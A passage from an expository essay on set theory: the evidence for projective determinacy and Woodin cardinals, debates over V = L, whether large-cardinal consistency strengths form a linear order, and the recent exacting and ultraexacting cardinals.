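In 1965 Robert Solovay showed that the opposite answers are also possible. He used forcing, starting from an inaccessible cardinal, to build a model in which every projective set has all three regularity properties. So if ZFC with an inaccessible is consistent, ZFC cannot decide whether every projective set has these properties.

### Infinite games

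Let A be a set of infinite sequences of natural numbers. Two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever. Player 1 wins if the resulting sequence is in A, and otherwise Player 2 wins. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move from the moves so far, and it is a winning strategy if the player who follows it wins whatever the opponent does. The game is determined if one player has a winning strategy.

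David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that a game is determined if Player 1 can win only by reaching some finite position from which victory is certain. Suppose Player 1 has no winning strategy. Whatever Player 1 does next, Player 2 has a reply that still leaves Player 1 without a winning strategy, since otherwise Player 1 would already have had one. If Player 2 always replies this way, Player 1 never reaches such a position, so Player 2 wins.

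Gale and Stewart also used the axiom of choice to construct an undetermined game, going through all possible strategies and making sure that each one loses at least once. When Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed the full axiom of determinacy in 1962, they therefore intended it for a smaller universe than V. Projective determinacy (PD) is the weaker axiom that the game is determined whenever A is projective. A stronger axiom, also thought to be compatible with choice, extends this to every set of reals in L(ℝ), the class built like L but starting with all the real numbers. The projective sets appear at the first step of this construction.

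### From a strategy to a perfect set

The proof that determinacy implies the perfect set property uses a game that Morton Davis analysed in 1964 (Larson 2010, *A Brief History of Determinacy*). Let A be a set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. At each turn, Player 1 plays a finite, possibly empty, string of digits, and Player 2 adds a single digit. Player 1 wins if the resulting infinite sequence is in A.

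Suppose Player 1 has a winning strategy and follows it. Player 2 has two options at every turn, and different choices lead to sequences that first differ where the choices first differ. All these sequences are in A, since Player 1's strategy always wins, and together they form a perfect subset of A.

Now suppose Player 2 has a winning strategy, and let x be any member of A. Call a position good if Player 2 has followed the strategy and the digits so far are the beginning of x. The opening position is good. If Player 1 could get from every good position to a longer good one, the game could produce x, and Player 2 would lose despite following a winning strategy. So there is a good position p after which, whatever further digits of x Player 1 plays, Player 2's strategy answers with a digit that is not the next digit of x. There are only two digits, so the next digit of x is the other one. The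 position p and the strategy therefore determine the rest of x, digit by digit. There are only countably many finite positions, so A is countable.

If Davis's game is determined, A is either countable or has a perfect subset. Coding finite strings as numbers turns the game into a standard one with a winning set no more complicated than A. The determinacy of other games implies measurability and the property of Baire. By refining these arguments, one can show that determinacy at level n implies all three properties for the projections at level n + 1.

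### Martin's theorems on analytic and Borel games

Solovay proved in 1965 that if a measurable cardinal exists, the projections at level 2 have all three regularity properties. Determinacy at level 1 has the same consequence, so it was natural to ask whether a measurable cardinal implies determinacy at level 1. Donald A. Martin proved in 1970 that it does.

Suppose A is analytic, meaning that it is the projection of a closed set C. Then a sequence x is in A exactly when (x, y) is in C for some y. For each x, the finite attempts to build such a y form a tree, which has an infinite branch exactly when x is in A. If there is no infinite branch, the tree's nodes can be labelled with ordinals that decrease along every branch. An infinite branch rules out such a labelling, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

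Martin's proof uses an auxiliary game in which Player 2 must also supply these labels, one at a time, from the ordinals below a measurable cardinal. Player 1 wins only if Player 2 breaks the rule for labels, which must happen at a finite stage, so Gale and Stewart's theorem shows that this game is determined. If Player 2 has a winning strategy for it, Player 2 can win the original game by following the same strategy and leaving out the labels.

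If Player 1 has the winning strategy, that strategy may depend on labels that Player 2 does not supply in the original game. But a measurable cardinal guarantees a large set H of ordinals such that labels from H affect Player 1's moves only through their order. Player 1 can therefore play the original game by imagining labels from H. If the result were outside A, Player 2 could have labelled the whole tree correctly from H and beaten the winning strategy, which is impossible.

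Borel sets are analytic, so a measurable cardinal also implies that every Borel game is determined. At the time, proofs in ZFC covered only the lowest few levels of the Borel sets. Martin proved determinacy for the next level using a weakly compact cardinal, which is much smaller than a measurable one, and Jeffrey Paris then proved the same result in ZFC alone. In 1975 Martin published a proof in ZFC for all Borel sets.

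Borel determinacy is thus a verifiable consequence in Gödel's sense, and Maddy's *Believing the Axioms. II* (1988) lists it as a successful prediction. Constructing an undetermined Borel game in ZFC would have shown that measurable cardinals are inconsistent. But like any verified consequence, Borel determinacy gives no reason to prefer measurable cardinals to a consistent rival such as V = L.

A theorem of Friedman's makes the use of very large sets look less strange. He showed that any proof of Borel determinacy must use the replacement axiom. For any fixed countable number of repetitions of the power set operation, there are Borel games whose determinacy takes more repetitions to prove. So even within ZFC, facts about fairly simple sets of reals can depend on much larger sets.

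### The Martin–Steel theorem

ZFC cannot prove determinacy at level 1, because that would imply that all level-2 sets are measurable, and in L some are not. Beyond level 1, even a measurable cardinal is too weak. In 1978 Martin derived level-2 determinacy from an axiom close to Kunen's contradiction. A year later W. Hugh Woodin derived all of PD, but beyond level 2 his hypotheses contradict the axiom of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is now reason to think those hypotheses are inconsistent even without choice. Deriving a statement from inconsistent hypotheses gives no reason to believe it, so at this stage large cardinals gave little support to PD.

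Weaker hypotheses soon proved sufficient. In 1984 Woodin replaced the inconsistent ones with a single axiom just short of Kunen's contradiction, and derived determinacy for L(ℝ). Later that year, building on work by Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah, he showed that if there is a supercompact cardinal, then every set of reals in L(ℝ) is regular. Shelah and Woodin looked for weaker assumptions that would still imply that the projective sets are measurable, and this led to the definition of a Woodin cardinal.

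Martin and John Steel proved the main theorem in August 1985. If there are n Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them all, then every game at level n + 1 is determined. Infinitely many Woodin cardinals therefore imply PD. The full proof is in Martin and Steel (1989), *A proof of projective determinacy*. By the end of 1985 Woodin had shown that infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable above them imply determinacy for L(ℝ).

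The measurable cardinal in the Martin–Steel theorem cannot simply be dropped. In 1986 Martin and Steel constructed models with n Woodin cardinals in which determinacy at level n + 1 fails. Like L, these models have a projective well-ordering of the reals, though a more complicated one.

### Recovering the axioms from their consequences

PD does not imply that V contains a Woodin cardinal. Suppose PD is true and let κ be the first Woodin cardinal. The stage Vκ satisfies ZFC and contains all the real numbers and all the strategies for the games, since a real number can code a strategy. So PD is true in Vκ, although Vκ contains no Woodin cardinal.

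But PD does imply that there are models with Woodin cardinals. Woodin proved that PD is equivalent to the claim that for every n there is a suitable model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals. "Suitable" means, roughly, that one can keep forming elementary embeddings of the model without producing an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Similar equivalences hold at individual levels of the projective hierarchy. For example, determinacy for the level-2 projections whose complements are also level-2 projections holds if and only if every real belongs to an inner model with a Woodin cardinal.

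Woodin also recovered determinacy from the good behaviour of sets of reals. His theorem also assumes a property called uniformization. A function uniformizes a set B of pairs if, for every x that has some y with (x, y) in B, it picks one such y. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a function exists, but the function may not be definable. A class of sets has the uniformization property if every set of pairs in the class has a uniformizing function that is also in the class. The table shows which half of each projective level has this property.

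| Assumption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC alone | complements | projections | undecided | undecided |
| V = L | complements | projections | projections | projections |
| PD | complements | projections | complements | projections |

Motokiti Kondô proved the entries for ZFC in 1937, John Addison those for V = L in 1959, and Yiannis Moschovakis those for PD in 1971. Under PD, the alternation continues through all the projective levels.

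Woodin proved that every game in L(ℝ) is determined if every set of reals there is measurable and has the property of Baire, and a certain natural class of sets there has the uniformization property. Any rival axiom that implies these properties therefore also implies determinacy in L(ℝ). In physics, by contrast, many incompatible theories can fit the same observations.

### Answers that forcing cannot change

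Solovay's model shows how forcing can change the facts about projective sets. Joseph Shoenfield had proved in ZFC that forcing cannot change whether certain statements are true. Logicians call these statements generically absolute. They include every statement of the form "there is a real x such that for every real y ...", if the rest of the statement mentions only x, y and natural numbers.

Woodin proved that if there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, every statement about L(ℝ) is generically absolute, meaning that forcing cannot change whether it is true. This includes all statements about projective sets, so set theorists can no longer use forcing to show that a question about these sets is open. V = L does not give this stability, because the statement that every real is constructible is true in L but becomes false when forcing adds a new real.

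Koellner argues that large cardinals allow more forcing extensions, and that the answers to questions about L(ℝ) stay the same in all of them. He is replying to theorists who suspected that large cardinals merely interfere with forcing. Woodin also proved a converse: if there are arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals and forcing cannot change the truth of any statement about L(ℝ), then every game in L(ℝ) is determined.

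Even with generic absoluteness, the theory is incomplete, because Gödel's theorems imply that it cannot settle some arithmetical sentences. But Koellner knows of no natural mathematical question about projective sets that PD leaves open.

### Theorems and judgments of value

Martin compared PD to a theoretical hypothesis in physics. In a remark that Maddy quotes, he wrote that the evidence for it is mostly a posteriori: "its consequences look right". Koellner's later argument relies on theorems that derive the axiom from its consequences. Determinacy in L(ℝ) extends the regular behaviour of simple sets to more complicated ones, and only determinacy can do this. Large cardinals imply it, and it implies that there are inner models with large cardinals. It also follows from incompatible assumptions. Woodin derived it from the existence of a certain kind of ideal on the first uncountable cardinal,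 and Steel derived it from the proper forcing axiom.

All of these are theorems, and a critic of the new axioms can accept every one. They count as evidence for the axioms only if one also accepts three further judgments. The first is that definable sets ought to be regular, or at least that this is more plausible than the alternative. The second is that it counts in an axiom's favour if forcing cannot change the answers that follow from it. The third is that agreement between different areas of mathematics is a sign of truth.

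These judgments are fallible, though not arbitrary. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it plausible that no such pieces occur among the level-2 projections, though ZFC cannot prove this. It also says that people might once have found it just as plausible that no such pieces exist at all, even though they do.

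Solomon Feferman and Shelah accept the theorems but do not conclude that PD is true. On their view, PD may be an attractive theory to work in, but V = L is also legitimate, and no fact makes either correct. Koellner compares this view to treating physical theories as useful fictions. But astronomers had reasons to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy even when no observation could distinguish the two systems.

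Accepting ZFC while rejecting all extrinsic evidence is harder to defend, because set theorists have argued for several of ZFC's axioms by their usefulness, as Maddy points out in *Believing the Axioms. I* (1988). For example, one standard textbook argues for the axiom of infinity because analysis is impossible without infinite sets.

### The case against V = L

Completeness alone does not favour PD, because V = L settles the same questions and gives the opposite answers. By Addison's theorem, V = L also decides whether Σ¹ₙ or Π¹ₙ has the uniformization property at each level n of the projective hierarchy.

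Set theorists object to V = L partly because it implies that irregular sets appear as early as the first two projective levels. The axiom of choice produces such sets, and many set theorists expected them to be too complicated to define. Moschovakis also objected to the proofs from V = L, which all rely on the well-ordering of the reals and explain nothing about level 1. A proof from determinacy typically works at every level, and at level 1 it gives a new proof of a classical theorem.

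In later work, including *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997), Maddy gives a different argument against V = L, that it is restrictive. Set theory is supposed to accommodate every kind of mathematical structure, so its axioms should allow as many as possible. A set theorist who accepts a measurable cardinal can keep every theorem derived from V = L by reading it as a theorem about L. One who accepts V = L has no similar way to reinterpret theorems about measurable cardinals, because L is then the only inner model and contains no measurable cardinals, so accepting V = L loses structures without gaining any.

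Joel David Hamkins has objected that V = L excludes less than this suggests. If V contains a countable model of ZFC with a measurable cardinal, and the model's ordinals are genuine ordinals, then by Shoenfield's theorem L contains such a model too. Someone who accepts V = L can therefore study measurable cardinals inside that model. Under Maddy's criterion, this is not a fair substitute, because the model lacks most of the ordinals, whereas L contains all of them. The argument against V = L then depends on how much it matters that the structures contain all the ordinals. It also depends on the aim of including as many structures as possible, which someone who values a definite and orderly universe may not share.

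### Was the regularity chosen in advance?

A critic can say that set theorists wanted definable sets to be regular, picked an axiom that makes them so, and counted the result as a success. This is largely true of the three regularity properties. Mycielski and Steinhaus recommended determinacy because it eliminates the odd sets that the axiom of choice produces.

The alternating pattern in the table is better evidence, because some mathematicians expected it before they had an axiom that implied it. In a 1967 talk, Addison discussed which pattern to expect for separation and reduction, two properties closely related to uniformization. Some people thought measurable cardinals would lead to the same pattern as V = L. A larger group, including Gödel, expected the alternation to continue. About a month after the talk, set theorists showed that determinacy implies the alternation.

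Moschovakis had a mathematical reason to expect it. The properties depend on ranking the members of a set by ordinals in a definable way. Giving each x the smallest rank among its witnesses carries a ranking from the complements at one level to the projections at the next. Moschovakis thought that taking the least upper bound of the ranks should carry a ranking from projections to complements. The proof failed because the resulting ranking was often trivial, but he thought the idea too natural to be completely wrong. In 1967 David Blackwell used an infinite game to give a new proof of a classical theorem about analytic sets. This suggested using a game to compare two upper bounds, and Moschovakis's proof works if such games are determined.

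This shows that nobody adjusted the axiom to fit the pattern, but not that the expected pattern is true. The expectation came partly from a sense that a zigzag should continue, and Maddy notes that the zigzag looks less regular if one starts the hierarchy from the Borel sets instead of the open sets.

The recovery theorem does not help here either. It rules out competing axioms with the same consequences for L(ℝ), but it does so because those consequences already amount to determinacy. Anyone who doubts that all sets in L(ℝ) are regular has exactly as much reason to doubt the axiom. Similarly, one of the consequences Zermelo listed in support of the axiom of choice turned out to restate it.

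### Is the mutual support circular?

Set theorists cite Woodin cardinals in support of determinacy and determinacy in support of Woodin cardinals. If neither had any other support, the argument would be circular, since two false statements can imply each other. Koellner replies that each has some plausibility of its own. Large cardinal axioms continue a series that begins with inaccessible cardinals, and determinacy is supported by its consequences for sets of reals. An implication between them then passes existing support from one to the other. Koellner also stresses that the connection is unexpected. Two number theorists who reach the same result have usually started from the same axioms, but here people went beyond the accepted axioms in different directions and arrived at the same place. The only known proofs of the recovery theorems use inner model theory, which on its face has nothing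 to do with games or measurability.

However, the two directions were not completely independent. Larson describes how Woodin found the definition of a Woodin cardinal by weakening one of Shelah's, while keeping it strong enough to make projective sets measurable. Woodin cardinals therefore imply regularity by design. Supercompact cardinals are a better example of independent support, because Solovay and William Reinhardt introduced them as a natural strengthening of measurable cardinals years before anyone knew that they imply determinacy in L(ℝ). The converse theorems are also better evidence, because choosing a definition strong enough for regularity did not guarantee that determinacy would yield models with Woodin cardinals.

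Even so, if Woodin cardinals exist, PD is true, but PD implies only that there are models containing Woodin cardinals. The evidence from sets of reals therefore supports the existence of such models, and one needs a further reason to believe that V itself contains Woodin cardinals. Someone who agrees with Barton that large cardinal axioms may be consistent but false can accept PD and all the theorems in its favour.

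## How independently proposed axioms line up by strength

Woodin cardinals and determinacy are one case of a wider pattern. For most pairs of axioms that set theorists study, they can prove that one has at least the consistency strength of the other, usually by relating both to a large cardinal. This holds even for axioms proposed for unrelated reasons. Large cardinals themselves have varied origins. Measurable cardinals come from questions about measures, Ramsey cardinals from the colouring of graphs, and strongly compact cardinals from logics with infinitely long formulas. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, asks why notions with such different origins should form a single order by strength. Harvey Friedman has called the comparability of naturally occurring strengths "one of the great mysteries" of the foundations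 of mathematics.

The usual claim is that natural theories are linearly ordered by strength, meaning that any two are comparable, and that this order is well-founded, meaning that no infinite sequence of them gets weaker at every step. John Steel has conjectured, in terms he calls vague, that every natural extension of ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus large cardinal axioms.

Some philosophers treat this order as a guide to new axioms. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) connects it with Maddy's advice to prefer theories that can interpret more. The advice is useful only if theories fall into a single order of strength, since otherwise it could recommend two theories that contradict each other. *The limits of arithmetical pluralism* (Cheng 2026) includes fit with this order among its criteria for choosing between incompatible extensions of PA.

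### Two constructions for each result

To prove that a statement is equiconsistent with a large cardinal axiom, set theorists need two constructions. Forcing usually turns a model with the large cardinal into a model of the statement. In the other direction, a model of the statement usually has an inner model with the large cardinal.

Solovay proved the forcing half of the best-known example in his work on the regularity of projective sets. His forcing makes every ordinal below an inaccessible cardinal countable, so the inaccessible becomes ω₁, the first uncountable cardinal. In the resulting model, all projective sets are regular. The model's L(ℝ) satisfies ZF and a weak form of choice, and every set of reals in L(ℝ) is measurable.

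The other half is easiest to follow for the perfect set property. Suppose every projective set has it. Then ω₁ is inaccessible in L. If it were not, ω₁ would be the next cardinal of L after some smaller κ. Since κ is countable in V, some real number a codes a counting of κ. Let L[a] be the inner model built like L but starting with a. In L[a], κ is countable and there is no cardinal between κ and ω₁, so the first uncountable cardinal of L[a] is the true ω₁. The argument that gives an uncountable set without a perfect subset when V = L also works for L[a]. The resulting set is projective, and it is uncountable in V because L[a] has the true ω₁. This contradicts the assumption.

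In 1984 Saharon Shelah proved the much harder result that ω₁ is also inaccessible in L if all projective sets are measurable. As Hamkins describes the result, an inaccessible cardinal has the same strength as the claim that Vitali's construction of a nonmeasurable set requires the axiom of choice. Shelah also showed that the property of Baire needs no large cardinal, because ZFC plus the statement that every projective set has this property is equiconsistent with ZFC. Determinacy implies all the regularity properties, but these properties differ in strength.

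Other statements match larger cardinals. In the table, ω₂ is the second uncountable cardinal.

| Statement | Large cardinal of equal strength | From the cardinal to the statement | From the statement to the cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tree of height ω₂ whose levels have at most ω₁ members has a branch of length ω₂ | Weakly compact | William Mitchell's forcing turns the cardinal into ω₂ | Jack Silver: ω₂ is weakly compact in L |
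| Some countably additive measure extends Lebesgue measure to every set of reals | Measurable | Solovay's forcing adds as many random reals as the size of the cardinal | Solovay: an inner model built from the sets of measure zero has a measurable cardinal |
| Every game on natural numbers is determined (in ZF) | Infinitely many Woodin cardinals | Woodin: forcing, followed by an inner model without choice | Woodin: an inner model obtained from determinacy has the Woodin cardinals |

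These statements come from infinite combinatorics, measure theory and the study of games, and nobody formulated them with these cardinals in mind.

### Agreement about arithmetic

A stronger theory usually proves at least as much about Π1 sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as a weaker one. Suppose T contains basic arithmetic and proves Con(S), the statement that S is consistent, and suppose S proves a Π1 sentence P. Then T proves that S proves P, because checking a proof is a finite computation. T also proves that if P had a counterexample, S would refute P, because the finite computation verifying the counterexample could be turned into a proof in S. So T proves that if P is false, S is inconsistent. Since T proves Con(S), it proves P.

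ZFC with a measurable cardinal proves that ZFC with V = L is consistent. It therefore proves every Π1 sentence that ZFC with V = L proves, although the two theories contradict each other about sets.

Part of this agreement would exist without any linear order. All Π1 theorems of consistent theories are true, so two consistent theories cannot prove conflicting Π1 sentences. Linearity also means that the Π1 theorems of one theory include those of the other, so a mathematician who moves to a stronger natural theory keeps all the Π1 theorems of the weaker one.

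Theories linked by forcing and inner models share more than their Π1 theorems. Neither method changes the natural numbers of a model, so neither changes which arithmetical sentences are true in it. The theories in each row of the table therefore prove exactly the same arithmetical sentences. In a passage that Walsh quotes, Steel also says that, given any two natural theories at least as strong as ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, one proves every statement about projective sets that the other proves.

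This claim excludes some theories that are easy to describe. One is ZFC with V = L and the statement that some transitive set is a model of ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. This theory proves that ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent, so it is strong enough for Steel's claim to apply. But it also disproves projective determinacy, because V = L does.

Hamkins gives a similar example in arithmetic. Let T be a large cardinal theory that proves there is an inaccessible κ. For every arithmetical sentence A, T proves "if ZFC proves A, then A is true", because Vκ is a model of ZFC with the same natural numbers as V. ZFC + Con(T) has greater consistency strength than T, but it cannot prove this implication when A is the negation of Con(T), since it would then prove its own consistency. So T proves an arithmetical sentence that the stronger theory does not.

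Many published theorems use Con(T) as a hypothesis, but Steel would deny that ZFC with Con(T) is a natural theory, because it assumes only that the large cardinals are consistent, not that they exist. He calls this an instrumentalist dodge. Excluding the theory for this reason preserves the pattern, but it makes belief in the cardinals part of what counts as natural. Someone who is undecided about whether they exist then cannot cite the agreement as neutral evidence that they do.

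### What goes wrong without "natural"

The order on all formal theories is neither linear nor well-founded. Hamkins proves that it is not linear using a sentence η, which asserts that for any proof of η from PA with Con(PA), some proof of ¬η has a smaller code number. PA with η and PA with ¬η are incomparable in strength, so each is stronger than PA. Maddy's advice to seek strength would then favour both η and ¬η. More generally, if S is weaker than T and both contain PA, two incomparable theories lie strictly between them.

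Defenders of linearity dismiss such sentences as logical tricks. Hamkins replies that self-reference is central to set theory, since Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable and Russell's paradox both rely on it. He also offers examples that he considers natural or nearly so.

One is a cautious version of ZFC, which lists the axioms of ZFC one at a time but stops if a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent is found. If ZFC with Con(ZFC) is consistent, no such proof exists, so the list never stops and contains every axiom of ZFC. Even so, the cautious theory is strictly weaker than ZFC in consistency strength, because the sentence stating that a theory is consistent depends on how its axioms are described. ZFC cannot prove that the list never stops. In some models of ZFC the list does stop, and there the listed axioms are consistent but ZFC is not.

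A more cautious person would also stop if they found a proof in ZFC that such a proof exists. Repeating this gives weaker and weaker descriptions of the same axioms, so the order is not well-founded. Hamkins also obtains incomparable versions by varying the reason for stopping.

Other examples from Hamkins directly assert that large cardinals exist. Among statements of the form "there are at least as many measurable cardinals as steps in this computation", some are incomparable in strength. The same is true of statements that a particular finite set of polygonal tiles can cover the plane. Tiling is an ordinary mathematical topic, but the tiles in the proof encode a specially designed program. Hamkins acknowledges that a natural kind of problem may have unnatural instances.

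Another objection is that these theories differ only in nonstandard models, whose natural numbers include extra members beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hamkins answers that every strict difference in strength between consistent theories depends on nonstandard models, because all models with only the ordinary natural numbers agree about which theories are consistent.

### Selection of axioms and tools

Part of the order comes from how set theorists defined large cardinals. They often defined a new one by strengthening an old one, and they got many of the larger ones by placing increasingly strict demands on an embedding. Hamkins quotes Mirna Džamonja, who expects that "once we get to be more inventive we shall have no linearity".

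Defenders of linearity rely on cases like the statements in the table above, which were not designed to line up by strength. Hamkins accepts these cases but thinks too few come from outside logic and set theory to establish a general phenomenon.

He also argues that the standard tools, forcing and inner models, could never reveal an incomparable pair. To show that S and T are incomparable, one needs a model of ZFC in which S is consistent and T is not, and another in which T is consistent and S is not. These models differ in which arithmetic statements are true, and the standard tools preserve arithmetic truth, so they cannot turn one model into the other. Set theorists who use only these tools can show that a pair is comparable but never that it is incomparable, which Hamkins calls confirmation bias.

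This explains why nobody has found a counterexample by the usual methods. It explains less well why so many comparisons succeed, because each equiconsistency result is a theorem, not merely a failure to find a difference. If strengths were scattered at random, set theorists should often have found lower and upper bounds that they could not make match.

Some pairs of axioms have not been ranked by strength, and defenders of linearity tend to play these cases down. According to Hamkins, nobody knows how one supercompact cardinal compares with two strongly compact cardinals, although strongly compact cardinals are among the oldest large cardinals. The exact strength of the proper forcing axiom is also unknown, though most set theorists expect it to match or nearly match a supercompact cardinal. A fair test of linearity would count these unresolved pairs as well as those whose order is known.

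### Theorems with a precise condition in place of "natural"

Computability theorists face a similar puzzle when they rank sets of numbers by how hard the sets are to compute. The ranking is neither linear nor well-founded, but the sets that come up in practice form a well-order. Donald A. Martin conjectured that the well-behaved operations on these ranks form a well-order, which avoids the need to define "natural". Hamkins asks defenders of linearity to find a comparable conjecture for theories.

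Walsh and Antonio Montalbán proved a result in this direction. Suppose a computable operation g turns each sentence A into a sentence g(A) and is monotone, meaning that if A implies B, then g(A) implies g(B). Suppose also that whenever A is consistent, g(A) is strictly stronger than A but follows from A together with the consistency of A. Then, for arbitrarily strong true sentences A, g(A) is equivalent to A together with its consistency statement. So no computable monotone operation always lies strictly between leaving a theory alone and adding its consistency. The operation behind sentences like η is not monotone. But Hamkins doubts that conditions like monotonicity capture what set theorists mean by "natural", because an axiom such as "there is a supercompact cardinal" is a single proposal and not the output of a uniform operation.

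In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) instead change how theories are ordered. They consider theories about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers that extend ACA₀, a base theory that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. A Π¹₁ sentence states that every set of natural numbers has some arithmetical property. They place T below U if U proves that all Π¹₁ theorems of T are true, a stronger requirement than proving Con(T). They show that there is no infinite descending sequence of theories whose Π¹₁ theorems are true.

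Each such theory therefore has an ordinal as its rank. For theories that extend a somewhat stronger base, the rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, an older measure based on which orderings the theory can prove to be well-founded. The theorem needs no notion of naturalness, but the order is not linear. Walsh's *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) notes that it has infinite sets of mutually incomparable theories. *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory* (2023) uses set-theoretic reflection principles to obtain orders that are linear and well-founded on large classes of theories, but these orders are only analogues of consistency strength.

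In October 2026, Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, proved linearity for consistency strength itself, on a restricted family of theories. The family contains ACA₀ and every theory obtainable from it by finitely many uses of these operations:

- combining two theories;
- asserting that all theorems of a theory up to a given complexity are true;
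- asserting the truth of all statements up to a given complexity that hold in every suitable ω-model of a theory, where an ω-model has the ordinary natural numbers and some of their sets;
- passing from a theory to the statements that it proves to hold in every ω-model of ACA₀.

The family includes several theories that logicians already studied, such as ATR₀, which allows arithmetical definitions to be repeated along any well-order. Together, the family's theorems make up the theory of bar induction, which is ACA₀ plus induction along every well-order. These theories are all far weaker than ZFC, so the theorem does not cover any large cardinal axiom.

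Pakhomov and Lazar also prove a general criterion for collections of theories that extend a common base theory and prove only true Π¹₁ sentences. It has two conditions. First, if two theories in the collection have the same Π¹₁ theorems, the base theory must prove that they do. Second, each theory must have the same Π¹₁ theorems as the base theory together with statements that the Π¹₁ theorems of the theories below it are true.

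The proof is by contradiction. If the order were not linear, there would be a minimal theory T₁ incomparable with some member, and a minimal T₂ incomparable with T₁. Minimality and the condition on the base theory imply that the same members lie below T₁ and T₂. By the other condition, T₁ and T₂ then have the same Π¹₁ theorems, so they occupy the same place in the order, which contradicts their being incomparable. Consistency strength gives the same order, because any extra comparison would make one of these theories prove its own consistency.

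The criterion may explain why theories are linearly ordered by strength. They are if all their strength comes from asserting the truth of what weaker theories in the collection prove. Pakhomov and Lazar could not apply it directly to their own family because their only proof of the condition on the base theory already uses linearity, so they used finite models of a modal logic instead. They leave open how many of the natural theories between ACA₀ and bar induction belong to the family. Extending the method to ZFC would require finding suitable operations there and the laws that govern them.

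### Exacting and ultraexacting cardinals

Some new large cardinals challenge another part of the usual picture, in which stronger axioms extend weaker ones without conflict. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, introduced exacting and ultraexacting cardinals. A cardinal λ is exacting if, for every ζ above λ, there are a subset X of the stage Vζ and an elementary embedding j from X to Vζ such that:

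- X contains λ and every member of Vλ, and a statement about members of X is true in X exactly when it is true in Vζ;
- j sends λ to itself but moves some ordinal below λ.

For an ultraexacting cardinal, X must also contain the restriction of j to Vλ. X cannot in general be all of Vζ, because Kunen's theorem implies that no stage of the form Vμ+2 has an embedding into itself that moves anything.

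Exacting cardinals contradict V = HOD. HOD is another inner model introduced by Gödel. It consists of the sets that are definable from ordinals and whose members, members of members, and so on are too. V = HOD is much less restrictive than V = L, and all the traditional large cardinals are compatible with it.

To derive the contradiction, let κ be the least ordinal that j moves. The sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on stays below λ. If its limit μ were less than λ, j would send μ to itself and embed Vμ+2 into itself, contrary to Kunen's theorem. So μ equals λ, which makes λ the limit of a countable sequence of smaller ordinals. If V = HOD, there is a definable well-ordering of all sets. The first countable sequence in that ordering whose limit is λ is definable from λ, so j sends it to itself. Since j also fixes the natural numbers, it fixes every term of the sequence. Some term ν is larger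 than κ, so j embeds Vν+2 into itself and moves κ, which Kunen's theorem again rules out.

Lücke and Poveda (2026) prove a more general version in *On cover exacting cardinals*. This version implies that λ is regular in HOD, meaning that HOD contains no sequence of ordinals below λ that has length less than λ and limit λ.

### Their place in the hierarchy

Aguilera and colleagues showed in 2024 that ultraexacting cardinals are consistent if I0 is. I0 is one of the strongest axioms not known to contradict ZFC. It asserts that for some λ, the class L(Vλ+1), built like L but starting with the members of Vλ+1, has an embedding into itself that moves an ordinal below λ. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), written with Gabriel Goldberg, proves the converse, so an ultraexacting cardinal is equiconsistent with I0.

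Exacting cardinals turned out to be weaker. Their strength lies strictly between I3, the axiom Laver used for his tables, and I2. I2 asserts that there is an embedding from V to an inner model M that contains all of Vλ, where λ is the first ordinal above the critical point that the embedding fixes. The upper bound comes from Prikry forcing. If κ is the critical point of an embedding slightly stronger than I3 provides, the forcing adds a countable sequence with limit κ and makes κ exacting. For the lower bound, an exacting cardinal implies that it is consistent for I3 cardinals to occur above every ordinal.

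Both notions therefore fit the linear order when considered alone, but ultraexacting cardinals behave unexpectedly alongside other large cardinals. Aguilera and colleagues prove that λ is ultraexacting if and only if, for every subset A of Vλ+1 that is definable from ordinals, Vλ+1 has an embedding into itself that preserves A. Large cardinals above λ make more complicated sets A available, and the embeddings must preserve these too. For example, a measurable cardinal above λ provides a set that codes all truths about L(Vλ+1). Together, an ultraexacting cardinal and this set imply that I0 cardinals can consistently occur above every ordinal. I0 alone doesn't guarantee this, because an I0 embedding acts only on L(Vλ+1).

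One I0 cardinal is as strong as one ultraexacting cardinal, but two I0 cardinals are much weaker than two ultraexacting cardinals. Set theorists therefore cannot work out the strength of a combination of axioms from the strength of each axiom alone. Exacting cardinals do not strengthen combinations in this way, since Prikry forcing can produce one while preserving other large cardinals.

### Exacting cardinals above an extendible cardinal

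A cardinal κ is extendible if for every α above κ, some embedding from Vα to a stage Vβ has critical point κ and sends κ above α. Woodin proved that if an extendible cardinal exists, V is either very close to HOD or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves V is close to HOD. An exacting cardinal λ above an extendible one would put V far from HOD, because λ would be regular in HOD but singular in V. If the existence of two such cardinals is consistent with ZFC, the HOD Conjecture is false, and so is Woodin's Ultimate-L Conjecture.

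If I2 is consistent, an exacting cardinal below an extendible one is consistent with V being close to HOD. When the exacting cardinal is above an extendible one, the known consistency proof starts from large cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice, whose consistency is much less clear.

In *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, Lücke and Poveda (2026) list as open whether ZFC rules out this arrangement. They show that I2 implies one of its consequences, that some model of ZFC has exacting cardinals above every ordinal, so that consequence is unlikely to lead to a contradiction.

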